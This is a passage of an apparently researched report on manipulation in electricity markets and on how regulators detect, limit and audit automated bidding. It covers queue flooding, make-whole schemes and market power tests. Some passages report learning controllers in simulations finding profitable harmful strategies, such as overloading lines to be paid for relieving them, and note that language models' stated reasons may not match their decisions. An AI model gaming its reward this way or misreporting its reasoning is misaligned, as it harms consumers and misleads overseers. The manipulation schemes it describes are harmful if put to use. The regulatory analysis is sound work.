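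In July 2013, JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million, including a $285 million penalty and $125 million in returned profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules. A US Senate investigation later found that one trader had advertised on his résumé, before JPMorgan hired him, that he had discovered a flaw in California's make-whole payment. People had therefore found the flaw by studying the settlement rules, and the operator's software processed the offers as its designers intended.

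Companies can respond just as strongly to a payment rule without breaking any law. German grid operators used to choose suppliers of reserve power by the price of keeping capacity ready, and paid separately for any energy. A supplier could therefore win with a low capacity price and charge a high price for energy. In 2018, Germany began to count part of the energy price as well. Poplavskaya and colleagues report that capacity prices then jumped while energy prices fell, and that both returned to normal soon after Germany abolished the new formula in mid-2019.

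### Bots in the Spanish order queue

Software played a much larger part in three cases that Spain's energy regulator, CNMC, decided in 2024. They concern OMIE, the exchange where companies in Spain and Portugal trade power for the same day and the next. In 2022, power sold for much more in France than in Spain, and a Spanish measure widened the gap from May. Anyone who could export to France made a large profit, but the cross-border lines had limited capacity.

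The exchange's rules turned this into a race, as CNMC's *Resolución del procedimiento sancionador incoado a Gesternova S.A* (2024) explains. At 15:10 each day, trading opened for the next day's hours. Shortly before 22:00, the exchange suspended all orders for those hours to hold an auction, then reactivated them in the sequence in which they had first arrived. New export capacity to France often appeared at about 22:00, and the seller whose order the exchange had processed first at 15:10 got the French price.

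The energy company Gesternova used a trading bot to fill the exchange's order queue just before trading opened. The exchange rejected 97.8% of the company's orders, mostly because they arrived too early or broke size limits. But it had to process each message before rejecting it, so competitors' orders had to wait. Once trading opened at 15:10, the next Gesternova message in the queue could be valid.

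On 13 December 2022, Gesternova sent more than 20,000 messages in three minutes, or over 110 a second. From the end of September to the end of December, more than a fifth of its accepted orders were first in the order book for their hour.

CNMC estimated that Gesternova gained €6.83 million more than it would have by selling at the average day-ahead price. CNMC proposed a fine of €6 million and later imposed it, according to ACER's *REMIT breaches* (2024). (REMIT is the EU regulation against insider trading and manipulation in wholesale energy markets.) Because the fine was smaller than the estimated gain, a profit-maximising controller given both figures in advance would still have flooded the queue. However, an honest seller might have made some of that gain, because Gesternova could have reached the front of the queue on some days without flooding it.

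People chose the strategy, even though only software could send 110 orders a second. OMIE repeatedly warned Gesternova, whose staff replied on 13 December that they knew how many orders they were sending, that the exchange's system forced them to do so to stay competitive, and that they would have to send more the next day. The regulator also noted that the mass sending resulted from how Gesternova used the software and was not inherent in it. OMIE disabled the application from 16 December.

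Gesternova argued that it had followed the rules in force and taken legitimate advantage of a price difference, and that consumers' prices hadn't changed. The regulator replied that companies may compete on price or speed, but may not stop the exchange from processing their rivals' orders. The main victims were other sellers, who lost the chance to sell at the French price.

CNMC's *Resolución del procedimiento sancionador incoado a Axpo Iberia S.L* (2024) describes similar behaviour by another company. Axpo entered 20,480 orders to sell power for the next day, 11.2% of the total. The exchange rejected 89% of them, and Axpo cancelled more than half of the rest. Its orders were first in the book less often than Gesternova's. CNMC fined Axpo €1.5 million.

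Axpo said it had broken the minimum gap between messages on only two days, in response to queues that competitors had already created. Gesternova had given much the same reason. If both were telling the truth, each company's orders gave the other a reason to send more, and together they could slow the whole exchange without agreeing or planning to. Two bots that adjusted their message rates to improve their place in the queue could escalate in the same way.

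In the third case, Neuro Energía acted through smaller electricity companies that it traded for, using the digital certificates of 34 of them, according to ACER's *REMIT breach* (2024). According to CNMC's *Resolución del procedimiento sancionador incoado a 35 agentes* (2024), OMIE reported that one group of companies filled the queue with purchase orders that the exchange rejected, while another group's sales orders reached the front.

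One client, Renewable Ventures, said it had hired Neuro to buy power and knew nothing about the scheme. It said Neuro had developed its own trading software, which OMIE had approved, and that Neuro's general director had taken full responsibility in an email. Neuro was fined €1.08 million. Its clients were in a similar position to a battery owner whose outside optimiser breaks a rule, because the orders were in the client's name and the client may not have known how the software worked.

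OMIE stopped ranking reactivated orders by arrival time in March 2023 and now puts the best price first. That month, it reported that the orders it associated with this group had moved to 21:49:59, the last second before the exchange fixed the new ranking.

Another Gesternova case did not depend on speed. World Energy reports that the company scheduled more than 64,000 MWh of solar power at night, although it had no storage, and later bought much of the power back at a lower price. CNMC put the gain at €6.2 million. World Energy doesn't specify whether a person or a program chose these offers. A program given only the prices in the two markets could have found the trade, and a hard limit on scheduled solar output after sunset would have prevented it.

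### What a controller would need to find these strategies

A controller can discover a strategy only if it can take the necessary actions and its score includes the resulting payment. The table applies these two conditions to the cases above.

| Strategy | What the software would need | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Reselling contracted power | The spot price and the value of using the power | Company managers |
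| Buying under a cap to sell above it | Access to the markets on both sides of the cap | Enron's traders |
| Inflating a baseline | A planning period that includes the later payments | Paper mills and their consultant |
| Overloading a line | Income from both the first sale and redispatch | Learning programs, in simulations |
| Collecting make-whole payments | The payment formula as part of its reward | JPMorgan's traders |
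| Flooding an order queue | Control over how many messages it sends and when | Company staff using bots |

Many controllers lack at least one of these. The Italian bidder in the second section chooses only prices and quantities, so it could never learn to flood a queue. A controller whose discount factor gives little weight to the next day's income would probably not waste power today to raise next week's baseline. But a designer who extends the planning period to improve the battery's ordinary trading also makes it easier for the controller to learn to inflate the baseline.

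Van der Holst and colleagues cite two simulation studies of local electricity markets, by Ye and colleagues (2022) and by Zhang, Montazeri and colleagues (2025), in which learning programs found inc-dec. The designers had included both markets in the simulation, and the programs learned by trial and error that inc-dec was the most profitable strategy, even though they had no information about other companies' costs or networks.

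In another simulation, a learning program developed a strategy that its designers had not programmed. The program controlled nine flexible consumers at the end of a rural network. Its reward was the income of nine nearby generators that sold reactive power, minus a penalty for impossible instructions. Grid operators use reactive power to keep voltages within limits and have to buy it close to where they need it. The generators' offers were fixed, so the program could influence their income only by changing when the consumers used electricity.

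The program learned to switch many consumers on at once, which pushed voltages or line loads to their limits. The grid operator's software then had to buy reactive power, which distant generators could not supply because the lines were full. The program found this strategy in all 15 training runs, each of which began from a different random starting point. On 12 weeks of new data, the generators' profit averaged more than four times what it would have been with normal consumption. Lines exceeded their limits about 2,200 times, compared with three times under normal consumption.

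The researchers chose a network they expected to be vulnerable and tripled its electricity demand. A second learning algorithm found nothing in the same network. These results show that a reward based only on profit can lead software to create a problem and collect payment for solving it, but they don't show how often this would happen on a real grid.

A language model may not need trial and error to find ways to exploit market rules. FERC's orders and Enron's memos are public and describe past schemes in detail, and a model may have been trained on them. If it also has access to a market's rulebook, it could look for a similar gap there, as JPMorgan's traders did. None of the experiments in the section on language models tested this.

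The real cases in this section are all ones that a company announced or an investigator uncovered, so they are a poor guide to how common such strategies are. Crude schemes, such as selling solar power at night, are easier to catch. Investigators also relied heavily on written records, such as the Enron memos and Gesternova's emails to the exchange. A controller that found a similar strategy by itself might leave no such record, and its owner might notice only a good month's profit. The lack of a proven real case in which software chose the strategy is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

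Counting suspected breaches instead would overstate the problem. ACER was reviewing 453 possible breaches of REMIT at the end of March 2026, but some may be unfounded, and the total doesn't show how many involved algorithms.

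## Market rules that limit or redirect profit-seeking

Regulators dealt with most of the schemes in the previous section only after the companies had collected their money. Many markets also have rules that apply before an offer can set the price. These rules change which offer earns the most, so they affect a profit-maximising controller even if nobody investigates it.

### Price caps and duties to offer

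A price cap limits what an owner can gain by withholding. In the first section's example, the coal plant could earn about $2.3 million an hour by asking for $23,200 per MWh and selling only 100 MW. Under a cap of $1,000, the same strategy would earn $96,000, still more than the $32,000 it would earn by offering at cost. Withholding would earn less than offering at cost only if the cap fell below $360, but the owner of a gas plant with running costs above the cap would then have no reason to start it.

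Critics object that caps also suppress the high prices that pay for rarely used plants. Suppose an emergency gas plant costs $120 per MWh to run and $100,000 per MW each year to own. At Australia's cap, a little over four hours of maximum prices a year would cover the cost of owning it. At a cap of $1,000 per MWh, covering that cost would take about 114 hours. If shortages are rarer than that, nobody builds the plant, even if consumers would have been willing to pay for it.

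A market can pay for capacity separately, or let the grid operator raise the price by a formula during a real shortage. Plants then earn scarcity income without their owners having to create a shortage.

Separate payments also have problems. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, says its capacity market is in a "credibility trap", in which high prices meant to attract new plants lead governments to step in to protect consumers, which makes the prices less credible to investors. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026) concludes that price signals covering one year aren't enough to attract the necessary investment. Scarcity income, whether from the spot market or a capacity payment, attracts new plants only if investors expect it to last.

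A cap can also be too low for a battery, because the energy it sells now might have earned more later. California has a "soft" cap of $1,000 per MWh, which owners can exceed under certain conditions. RTO Insider's *FERC Approves CAISO Request to Lift Soft Offer Cap for Hydro, Storage* reports that the federal regulator, FERC, agreed to let batteries bid above it in the real-time market to reflect opportunity costs within the day. In February 2026, FERC abolished a separate soft cap on spot sales negotiated directly between companies across the western US, according to *FERC Eliminates WECC Soft Price Cap* (Reiter, Hug and colleagues, 2026).

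Caps don't prevent physical withholding, so some markets also require owners to offer their capacity. ISO New England (2025), which runs the grid in six north-eastern states, suspects physical withholding when an owner keeps back more than 10% of a plant's capacity or 100 MW, whichever is lower, or any amount if the plant is in a congested area. The operator's market monitor then asks for an explanation and checks the effect on the price before considering sanctions.

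CAISO's *Market Power Mitigation Procedures* (2026) defines uncompetitive conduct as conduct that wouldn't be in a company's economic interest if it had no market power. An investigator could test a controller against this definition by repeating the controller's calculation with prices held fixed, as the section on withholding described. Under the same rules, selling in another market at a higher price doesn't count as withholding.

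A duty to offer has little effect without a limit on the offer price, because an owner can comply by offering everything at the market-wide price cap. The duty also doesn't guarantee that a battery has any energy left to sell.

### Replacing high bids automatically

Some US grid operators check for market power every time they clear the market and replace bids that are too high. California's operator, CAISO, applies a three-pivotal-supplier test to each transmission line that is at capacity.

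Suppose a transmission line into a city is full, so the operator needs 500 MW from plants on the city's side. Company A can supply 300 MW, B 250 MW and C 200 MW, and several small companies can supply a combined 400 MW.

| Companies removed | Capacity left (MW) | Enough to supply 500 MW? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 850 | Yes |
| A and B | 600 | Yes |
| A, B and C | 400 | No |

The area fails the test because it could not manage without its three largest sellers combined, although it could easily manage without any one of them. A plant's capacity counts only to the extent that it reduces the flow on the line. If each extra megawatt from a 100 MW battery cuts the flow by half a megawatt, the battery counts as 50 MW.

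In the real-time market, CAISO adds back any output that the three largest sellers couldn't withdraw in time. If their running plants can't drop below 120 MW in the next few minutes, 520 MW remain and the area passes. Batteries can stop almost at once, so their owners benefit little from this allowance.

CAISO excludes from the top three any company that buys more power than it sells on average over a year, since such a company usually loses from high prices. But a net buyer over the year may be a net seller on a summer evening, and the calculation doesn't include financial hedge contracts.

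Choosing to remove three suppliers rather than one is a judgement about how much caution is worthwhile. CAISO's *Analysis of Structural System-Level* examined the whole Californian market and found that it appeared competitive much more often when the calculation removed only one or two suppliers instead of three. A stricter test protects consumers better, but it also replaces more bids that were high for good reasons.

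If the area fails the competition test, CAISO caps a plant's bid at the higher of its reference bid, which is an estimate of the plant's costs, and the price that would have applied without the uncompetitive line.

ISO New England uses a conduct-and-impact test, which gives suppliers more room before the operator intervenes. A pivotal supplier's offer fails the conduct part if it exceeds the plant's reference level by more than 300% or $100 per MWh, whichever is lower. The software then calculates the price twice, once with the actual offers and once with reference levels in place of the offers that failed. Those offers fail the impact part if they raised the price by more than 200% or $100, whichever is lower. The software replaces an offer only if it fails both parts.

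For example, a plant with a reference level of $60 offers at $170, which raises the price from $70 to $150. The offer fails the conduct test but passes the impact test, because the price rose by only $80. Behind a full transmission line, both limits fall to 50% or $25. The same offer would then fail both tests, and the software would cut it to $60.

The monitor gives each company its own reference levels, so a controller could work out the highest offer that would pass the conduct test. In the example, a pivotal 500 MW plant could be offered at $160/MWh without failing. If this raised the market price from $60 to $160/MWh, the owner would gain $50,000 an hour. The thresholds limit the markup, but the controller can still pursue any profit available below them.

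PJM also replaces some offers automatically, but market power still affects its prices. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent monitor, attributes $7.57 per MWh of the average price in the first half of 2026 to market power, up from $5.75 a year earlier (*Market Monitoring Report*, 2026). That rise accounted for about 9% of the total price increase. Fuel costs and the penalty prices that apply when lines are overloaded added much more.

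Reference costs can also limit the make-whole scheme from the previous section. Owners in California can register start-up and minimum-running costs of up to 150% of CAISO's estimate. Under this cap, the plant that cost $4,000 an hour and registered $8,000 could register no more than $6,000, which would halve its profit.

### What a battery should have bid

A reference bid for a gas plant starts from the price of gas. For a battery, CAISO has to estimate what the owner gives up by selling now. CAISO's *Storage Design and Modeling* (2026) sets out the current formula, which in simplified form is:

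reference bid = 1.1 × the higher of (E/η + w) and O

Here E is the average price in the cheapest hours in which the battery could charge, η is its efficiency and w is its operating cost per MWh. O is the opportunity cost, which for a four-hour battery is the fourth-highest hourly price of the day. A full battery that sells early has to skip one of its four planned selling hours, and it loses the least revenue by skipping the one with the lowest price.

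Suppose a four-hour battery has the same costs as the one in the second section, so E/η + w is about $33.50. If the day's four highest prices are $180, $150, $130 and $110, O is $110 and the reference bid is $121.

In the real-time market, the formula uses prices from the day before and gives one figure for the whole day. If a power station fails at 5 pm and evening prices are rising towards $400, a bid of $121 would sell the battery's energy too soon. By the last expensive hour, the energy may be worth only what it could earn the next day, and $121 is then too high. The figure can also rise when other owners' high offers have pushed up the day-ahead price.

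In July 2026, CAISO proposed multiplying the opportunity cost by 1.4 instead of 1.1, and by up to another 1.4 in the hours before the peak. It would also scale the day-ahead prices to bring them closer to expected real-time prices. Ignoring that scaling, the example's reference bid would be about $216 before the peak and $154 during it. CAISO also wants a minimum reference bid based on gas prices, partly to stop batteries from running ahead of hydro plants when it has replaced both their bids.

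CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring objects that these figures would greatly overstate batteries' costs, especially at the peak, when local market power is the greatest concern. It found that in 2024 and 2025 the fourth-most-expensive hour was most often between 9 and 10 pm, so the larger multiplier could still apply during much of the evening peak. The Department wants a multiplier below one in those hours, and a draft from May 2026 allowed values as low as 0.6.

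Setting a battery's reference bid too low or too high can hurt consumers, since a low bid can empty the battery before the hours when power is most needed and a high one can let its owner raise the price. But the Department has found little evidence that low reference bids make batteries discharge too early, so the case for raising them this far is weak. CAISO plans a draft final proposal by the end of 2026.

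### Bans on manipulation and the question of intent

Enforcing a ban on manipulation, unlike replacing a bid, often requires someone to establish why the owner made the bid. This is a problem when a program chose the bid, for example if a controller learns by itself to overload a line and collect payments for relieving it, as learning programs did in the simulations described in the previous section.

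Under the US anti-manipulation rule, FERC must show fraud or deception in connection with the sale or transmission of electricity, and that the company acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. If nobody at the company knew what the controller had learned, FERC would struggle to show this for conduct in the first month. If staff then saw unusual income from relieving the line, understood its source and left the software running, the case would be much stronger.

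A separate FERC rule on accurate information does not require intent to deceive. A seller that submits false information breaches the rule unless it took due care to prevent this, so a breach depends on how well the seller supervised its software. *Schakowsky, Casten, Beyer Reintroduce Energy Consumer Protection Act* (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, 2026) describes a bill that would let FERC ban companies from the market for manipulation or false information. The bill would increase the penalty but would not make intent easier to prove.

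Article 5 of the EU's REMIT regulation bans both market manipulation and attempts at it. Manipulation includes orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It also includes orders that hold the price at an artificial level, unless the trader had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice. Neither form requires proof of intent, but an attempt does, because its definition refers to what the trader was trying to achieve. The controller's owner could therefore be in breach from the first day if the controller's schedules misled the market, but a failed version of the same strategy would be harder to punish.

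Besides its own version of REMIT, Britain has a licence condition that forbids generators to obtain an excessive benefit when a power line is full, for example by charging the grid operator too much, or paying it too little, to reduce their output. Suppose a gas plant behind a full line saves £70 of fuel on each MWh it doesn't produce. It should be willing to pay the operator roughly £70 per MWh to cut its output. If its software offers only £10, the plant gains £60 per MWh from the congestion. The regulator can compare the bid with the plant's costs without establishing intent, though it still has to decide what counts as excessive.

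Australia's rule against false or misleading bids treats each bid as a statement to the market that the bid won't change unless conditions do. The bid is false if the owner had no genuine intention of keeping to it, or no reasonable basis for the statement. The rule therefore targets surprise changes and largely leaves open economic withholding alone. Under this rule, an owner can offer a battery's power at $1,000 all day, however little the energy cost, but can't offer it at $150 while planning to switch to $1,000 just before dispatch.

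If a person set the software to make late switches, that setting is evidence of the plan. If the software learned to make them, there may be no plan, but a court may still infer from a pattern of conduct that the bids were misleading. The requirement for a reasonable basis also helps, because an owner that has seen its software reverse its bids every evening has little reason to expect the next bid to stand.

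Rebids must also have a reason. The current guideline on those reasons took effect in July 2021, and the AER has made only minor changes since. In March 2026 the AER began a review that also asked for views on artificial intelligence. It then postponed further revisions because AEMO had proposed pausing a related reform that the review was meant to take into account. Until the guideline changes, the record-keeping suggestions in the AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third party services* (2026) remain voluntary.

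The Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission in response to the AER's consultation paper* (2026) argues that there is no way to tell a legitimate rebid from one made simply to increase profit. The Centre, which represents consumers, wants a rule change to give the AER stronger powers. However, a legitimate rebid usually increases profit too, so a workable rule would need something like CAISO's definition of uncompetitive conduct. AFMA, the financial industry's association, wants regulators to draw on financial markets' experience instead (*Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline*, 2026).

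In 2019, Australia's parliament also banned electricity offers made dishonestly or for the purpose of distorting spot prices. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) has since contributed to a review of that law, in *Review of the effectiveness of the Prohibiting Energy Market Misconduct (PEMM) Act* (2025), and to a consultation on strengthening it, in *Strengthening the Prohibiting Energy Market Misconduct provisions*. A test of purpose works well against a trader's written plan but less well against software whose only stated purpose is profit.

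### Why competition law may not cover tacit collusion

Competition law generally bans agreements between rivals and some looser forms of cooperation, but it doesn't usually ban a company from watching its rivals and acting on what it sees. Although a court can order companies to stop meeting, it can't easily order them to set prices as if they didn't know how their rivals would react. If several battery owners' programs learn separately to keep offer prices high, there may be no agreement to punish.

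Chan (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion and Australian Competition Law*, concludes that Australian law doesn't prohibit algorithmic collusion in the National Electricity Market. AEMC staff say it is unclear whether the bans on cartels, concerted practices or misuse of market power apply, and that no court has tested them on pricing algorithms.

*Revisiting the Notion of Agreement in Australian Cartel Law* takes a broader view of the existing law. It argues that parallel algorithms, which competitors use to respond to the market in the same way, should count as an agreement, though this would be hard to prove. It classes algorithms that signal price intentions to rivals as a concerted practice. Neither category clearly includes programs that learn separately to keep prices high, so the gap Chan identifies may be narrower than Chan suggests but still exist.

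Chan proposes two amendments. The first would require generators that want to use AI to notify the ACCC when their algorithms change. The second would extend the ban on concerted practices to cases where economic analysis later shows collusion that the company knew about and took no reasonable steps to prevent. If a consultant warned three owners that their programs were punishing price cuts, and they carried on, they could be liable even if they had never communicated with each other.

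This would deal with the problem of intent, because failing to act on a warning is human conduct. The economic analysis would be harder, since even with full control of a simulated market, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou could not always distinguish collusion from ordinary market power. Requiring awareness could also encourage owners not to check, unless the law treated not checking as a failure to take reasonable steps.

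The AEMC staff object that it is hard to define which changes an owner must report. Software that retrains nightly changes each time, and its owner may not understand the effect. Reporting would also raise costs, which could discourage small companies from using the software that lets them compete.

Automatic bid replacement fills part of the gap. California's test checks whether demand could be met without the three largest sellers, so it can catch high offers from three companies without evidence that they communicated or coordinated. But bid replacement works only if the reference bids are sound, and those based on recent market prices could rise along with a collusive price.

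There is little guidance in Britain on how competition law would apply. The energy regulator can enforce that law, but the CMA's *Annual report on concurrency for 2026* (2026) describes only one energy case in the year to March 2026, and it concerned gas connections.

### Changing the market instead

Rules can also make withholding less profitable without restricting bids. Contracts do this, as explained in the section on withholding, but only for owners that sign them. The AER found that five companies accounted for most of the contract volume that energy companies reported. Other companies said that credit limits and cash deposit requirements made it hard to take part. Easier access to contracts could therefore help small companies compete and leave less of the large companies' output exposed to the spot price.

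New plants weaken market power by giving buyers alternatives. The AEMC staff calculate that the ten largest companies generated nearly 80% of the NEM's electricity in 2023, and they recommend keeping planning and connection costs as low as possible. The recent growth in batteries shows how quickly new entry can help, but it also narrows the price differences that batteries profit from. The AER expects this to affect future investment, and 6.8 GW of coal and gas capacity is due to close in 2028 and 2029.

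Consumers who respond to prices can have the same effect as new plants. In the earlier example, holding back a 100 MW battery raised the price from $120 to $150 and gained the owner $18,000, because the owner was still selling another 1,000 MW. If consumers had cut their use by 60 MW, the price would have reached only $132 and the gain would have disappeared. With any larger cut, the owner would have earned more by discharging the battery.

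AEMO has proposed pausing Australia's plan to bring more responsive consumers and small devices into dispatch. A delay would affect the rebidding guideline and postpone a check on market power that doesn't depend on proving anything about software.

The AEMC staff's more contentious suggestion is to publish less market data. AEMO updates its dispatch forecasts every five minutes, and commercial services can use its data to show a company roughly how much each competitor is due to produce. Companies can also pay to run their own bids through a copy of the dispatch program. The staff suggest that AEMO could delay releasing past bids and prices, or publish only the network limits that currently affect dispatch.

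A study of petrol stations in Perth, where retailers could see each other's prices for the next day, found that tacit collusion raised margins by up to 57% between 2010 and 2015. The public price data made this collusion easier. Chan favours less transparent bidding.

The benefits of hiding bids are less certain with learning software. Some of Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's agents appeared to punish rivals whose offers they couldn't see. Hiding bids would hurt small companies most, because companies with large portfolios learn a lot about the market from their own plants. It could also worsen the forecasts that batteries rely on.

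Permanent secrecy would also make abuse harder for outsiders to detect, as California's anonymous bids already do. A delay of a few months would be a better compromise, since old bids are of little use for punishing a recent price cut but just as useful for research. The AEMC itself was slow to open this debate to the public. Its staff paper dates from July 2024 but came out only in September 2025, according to *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper ‘Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion’* (McArdle, 2025).

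### When the regulator writes the profit formula

A network company's profit depends on how the regulator calculates its revenue. In a simple form:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + s × K

A regulated company's extra profit is (s − r) × K, where s is the allowed rate of return, r is the return investors require, and K is the value of the company's equipment. When s is higher than r, the company earns more by owning more equipment, even if customers don't need it. Economists call this the Averch–Johnson effect, after Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson, who described it in 1962. Later studies have found mixed evidence of it in practice.

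Suppose a network company can relieve an overloaded line with a $100 million upgrade or by paying a battery owner $5 million a year. With an allowed return of 7% and depreciation of $2.5 million, the upgrade costs customers $9.5 million in the first year. If investors require a return of only 6%, the upgrade earns the company $1 million more than they require that year, and the battery contract earns it nothing. Planning software would choose the upgrade if it maximised the company's profit and the battery if it minimised customers' bills.

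The regulator can change this result by letting the company keep part of any saving. A 30% share of the $4.5 million difference is $1.35 million, which makes the battery contract the more profitable choice. The regulator then needs a reliable estimate of what the upgrade would have cost, and the company has a reason to exaggerate that cost.

The Australian outage incentive that the AER suspended in 2025 was also meant to align a network's profit with the interests of the market. It adjusted a company's revenue according to the number of five-minute intervals in which its outages restricted dispatch at a cost of more than $10 per MWh. This simple count does not reflect how serious each interval is. Ten intervals at $5,000 per MWh count half as much as twenty at $11, so scheduling software that maximised this reward would choose the more damaging outage.

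A replacement could measure the cost of each outage. But that cost depends partly on how nearby generators bid while the line is out of service, so a network company could lose revenue because a generator's controller withheld capacity when it was profitable to do so.

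## How a controller's objective can be audited

Several rules in the previous section depend on why a controller made an offer. To judge whether a late rebid was misleading, or whether an offer made sense only because it raised the price, a regulator needs evidence of what the software was maximising. An auditor can look for this evidence in the written objective and code, records of individual decisions, the software's behaviour during tests, and the bids it sent to the market. Any of these sources can be misleading, so an auditor has to check them against one another.

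### Reading the objective and the code

For a controller that forecasts and optimises, the auditor can start with the formula. It matters most whose earnings the formula counts, and whether the forecast price changes with the battery's own offer. Leaving out costs and the value of saving energy for later, a controller that counts only the battery and takes prices as given maximises p × d in each period, where p is the forecast price and d is the energy sold. A controller that counts the owner's other plants and its own effect on the price maximises:

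p(d) × (d + g)

Here g is the other plants' output that the owner hasn't sold in advance, and p(d) is the software's price forecast if the battery sells d. An auditor who finds both terms in the code knows that the controller can calculate when withholding is profitable, even if there is nothing about withholding in the manual.

A harmless formula can still lead to withholding if someone enters misleading settings. Suppose a battery-only controller could sell at $120 per MWh, and battery wear actually costs $10 per MWh. If a trader enters a wear cost of $130, the controller keeps the battery idle. The code would pass an inspection, so the auditor also needs the settings and a history of who changed them.

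Code reveals less about a controller that learned by trial and error. The reward formula shows what training encouraged, but the controller's offers come from the numbers inside a trained network, which nobody can read as a strategy. AEMC staff cite a 2021 working paper by Courthoud, which shows that the information an algorithm receives may not reveal whether it can learn to collude either.

Companies have a fair reason to keep their code secret, because competitors could copy it. A confidential inspection removes most of this risk, but it requires the regulator to have staff who understand both the software and the market.

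### What European regulators can ask for

Article 5a, which the European Union added to its REMIT regulation in 2024, requires companies that trade by algorithm to test their systems fully and monitor them properly. The systems must have enough capacity and suitable trading limits, must not send erroneous orders or contribute to a disorderly market, and must comply with REMIT and the exchange's rules. The company must also have a plan for when the systems fail.

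A company that trades by algorithm must report this to its national regulator and ACER. The national regulator can then ask the company to describe its strategies, trading limits and main compliance controls, and to give details of its tests. The company must keep records of all of these for five years.

The article doesn't mention source code or require companies to disclose the objective. A company could truthfully write that its software "optimises a battery against price forecasts", which would describe either of the formulas above. A regulator would learn more by asking whether the forecasts include the battery's effect on the price, and which other plants and contracts the software takes into account.

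The article also does not list the forecast behind each order among the records, so a company could have five years of strategy documents and still be unable to reconstruct one evening's bids. But the records must be good enough for the regulator to monitor compliance, which gives it an argument for requesting more.

Many companies apparently haven't even submitted a notification, since ACER's register has 671 declarations among 21,169 companies. The notification rule covers software that a company builds itself and, according to ACER's *Open letter on the notifications of algorithmic trading and direct electronic access* (2024), outside suppliers' algorithms, however simple they are. It doesn't apply to a program that only suggests trades, because a person has to check each suggestion before acting on it. A company might therefore stay off the list if its trader approved every suggestion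 without reading it, though a regulator could argue that this barely counts as human intervention.

The algorithm codes that ACER will receive from 29 October 2027 could show researchers when a company switched software, letting them compare its bids before and after. The petrol station researchers had to guess when stations had switched from price changes. However, the codes won't show the software's objective, and a code could stay the same after the owner retrains the software or changes its settings.

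The revised regulation also requires companies to report their exposures, including contracts they signed outside an exchange. These reports could be as useful to an auditor as the algorithm codes, because they help show whether an owner gained from a higher price.

### Records of individual decisions

Australia has no equivalent of Article 5a, but the AER set out its expectations in a bulletin on automated bidding dated 5 August 2026. The AER says auto-bidding now accounts for the vast majority of rebids from batteries and renewable plants. It suggests that owners record the instructions a program relied on for each rebid, including the trigger and its threshold. Automatic logs would be enough if they captured the inputs, decision logic and outputs of every bidding decision.

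In the first section's example, an auto-bidder moved 100 MW to the $1,000 step at 5 pm because a new forecast showed a price of $900 at 7 pm. A good log would contain that forecast, the time it arrived and the rule it triggered, such as "save energy if a later price is at least $200 higher". An auditor could compare the forecast with the market operator's data and check that the rule was already in place before 5 pm. The bid file alone might not allow these checks. AEMC staff understood that the files from Fluence's Mosaic software, though technically compliant, were usually fairly simple and contained limited information.

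If the controller is a neural network, the "decision logic" is the network itself, so the owner has to keep the exact version that made each bid. If it is a language model, its written explanation may not match what produced the decision, as the pricing experiments showed. The owner also controls the log and could edit it later. Sending the regulator a digital fingerprint of each day's log would make later edits detectable without revealing the log's contents.

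Nobody could read all these records. Even a random sample of several thousand rebids could miss most of the important ones, because the opportunity to raise prices may last only a few hours. Auditors would do better to sample more heavily from times when a supplier was pivotal or a power line was at capacity.

The bulletin is not legally binding, although the bidding rules behind it are. An owner who ignores the bulletin may find it harder to defend a suspicious bid.

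### Supervising software from an outside supplier

The AER considers it riskier for software to send bids straight to the market operator if the owner cannot check or adjust them. Batteries rebid too often for a person to check each bid carefully, so in practice supervision has to mean setting limits in advance, watching for unusual patterns and being able to stop the software.

Someone has to be present to stop the controller, and the anecdotes about unattended overnight bidding suggest that there may not always be. Australia's rules require companies to have staff available at all times to respond immediately to dispatch instructions, but AEMC staff note that such rules promote accountability only if someone regularly checks compliance. Generators already have to provide contact details for these staff, so a regulator could start by calling them overnight.

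Owners remain liable for what an outside supplier's software does, so the AER suggests that they investigate a supplier before signing a contract, make sure they understand the product and can adapt it to their circumstances, and audit it routinely afterwards. Owners should also have a backup plan for technical faults.

ESMA, the EU's financial markets authority, has issued a briefing for national supervisors on the governance, testing and outsourcing of trading algorithms. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a firm that uses an outside algorithm must be able to monitor, suspend or end the algorithm's trading without the supplier's consent. A battery owner could include the same right in its contract with an optimiser.

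Shared software creates a further problem, because one supplier may bid for several competitors. The AER expects each owner's bids to reflect its own equipment, portfolio and commercial aims. For example, suppose two companies each own a 100 MW battery. As in an earlier example, the price starts at $150 and falls by 30 cents for each megawatt the batteries sell, and energy is worth $100 later.

| How the software treats the two batteries | Sales per battery (MW) | Price ($ per MWh) | Gain per battery over waiting ($ per hour) |
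|---|---|---|---|
| As competitors | 56 | 117 | 926 |
| As one block | 42 | 125 | 1,042 |

When the same software bids for two battery owners, both earn more if it treats their batteries as one block, so they have little reason to complain and may not even know. An auditor could test for this by rerunning the software for one owner after changing only the other owner's private data, such as its battery's charge level. If the first owner's offer changes, the software is using one client's confidential information to bid for another. If the offer stays the same, the software may still have learned to keep prices high using only public data.

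### Replaying one hour with different assets

A similar test can show whether a battery's offer depends on what else its owner sells. The auditor runs a copy of the software with the forecasts, rival bids, battery charge and grid conditions from a real evening, and changes only the owner's other assets and contracts. This avoids the main weakness of the AER's ownership comparison in New South Wales, which had to compare different batteries.

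The example below uses the 100 MW battery from the section on withholding. The price is $120 per MWh if the battery discharges for an hour and $150 if it holds its energy. It can sell the held energy an hour later for $100 per MWh. In the last replay, the auditor also fixes the software's assumed price at $120, whatever the battery does. As before, the table leaves out running costs and fixed contract income.

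| What the software is told | Discharge now ($) | Hold ($) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner has only the battery | 12,000 | 10,000 | Discharge |
| The owner also sells 1,000 MW from other plants | 132,000 | 160,000 | Hold |
| The owner has the same plants but has sold 1,000 MW ahead | 12,000 | 10,000 | Discharge |
| The owner has the same plants and no contracts, and the price is fixed | 132,000 | 130,000 | Discharge |

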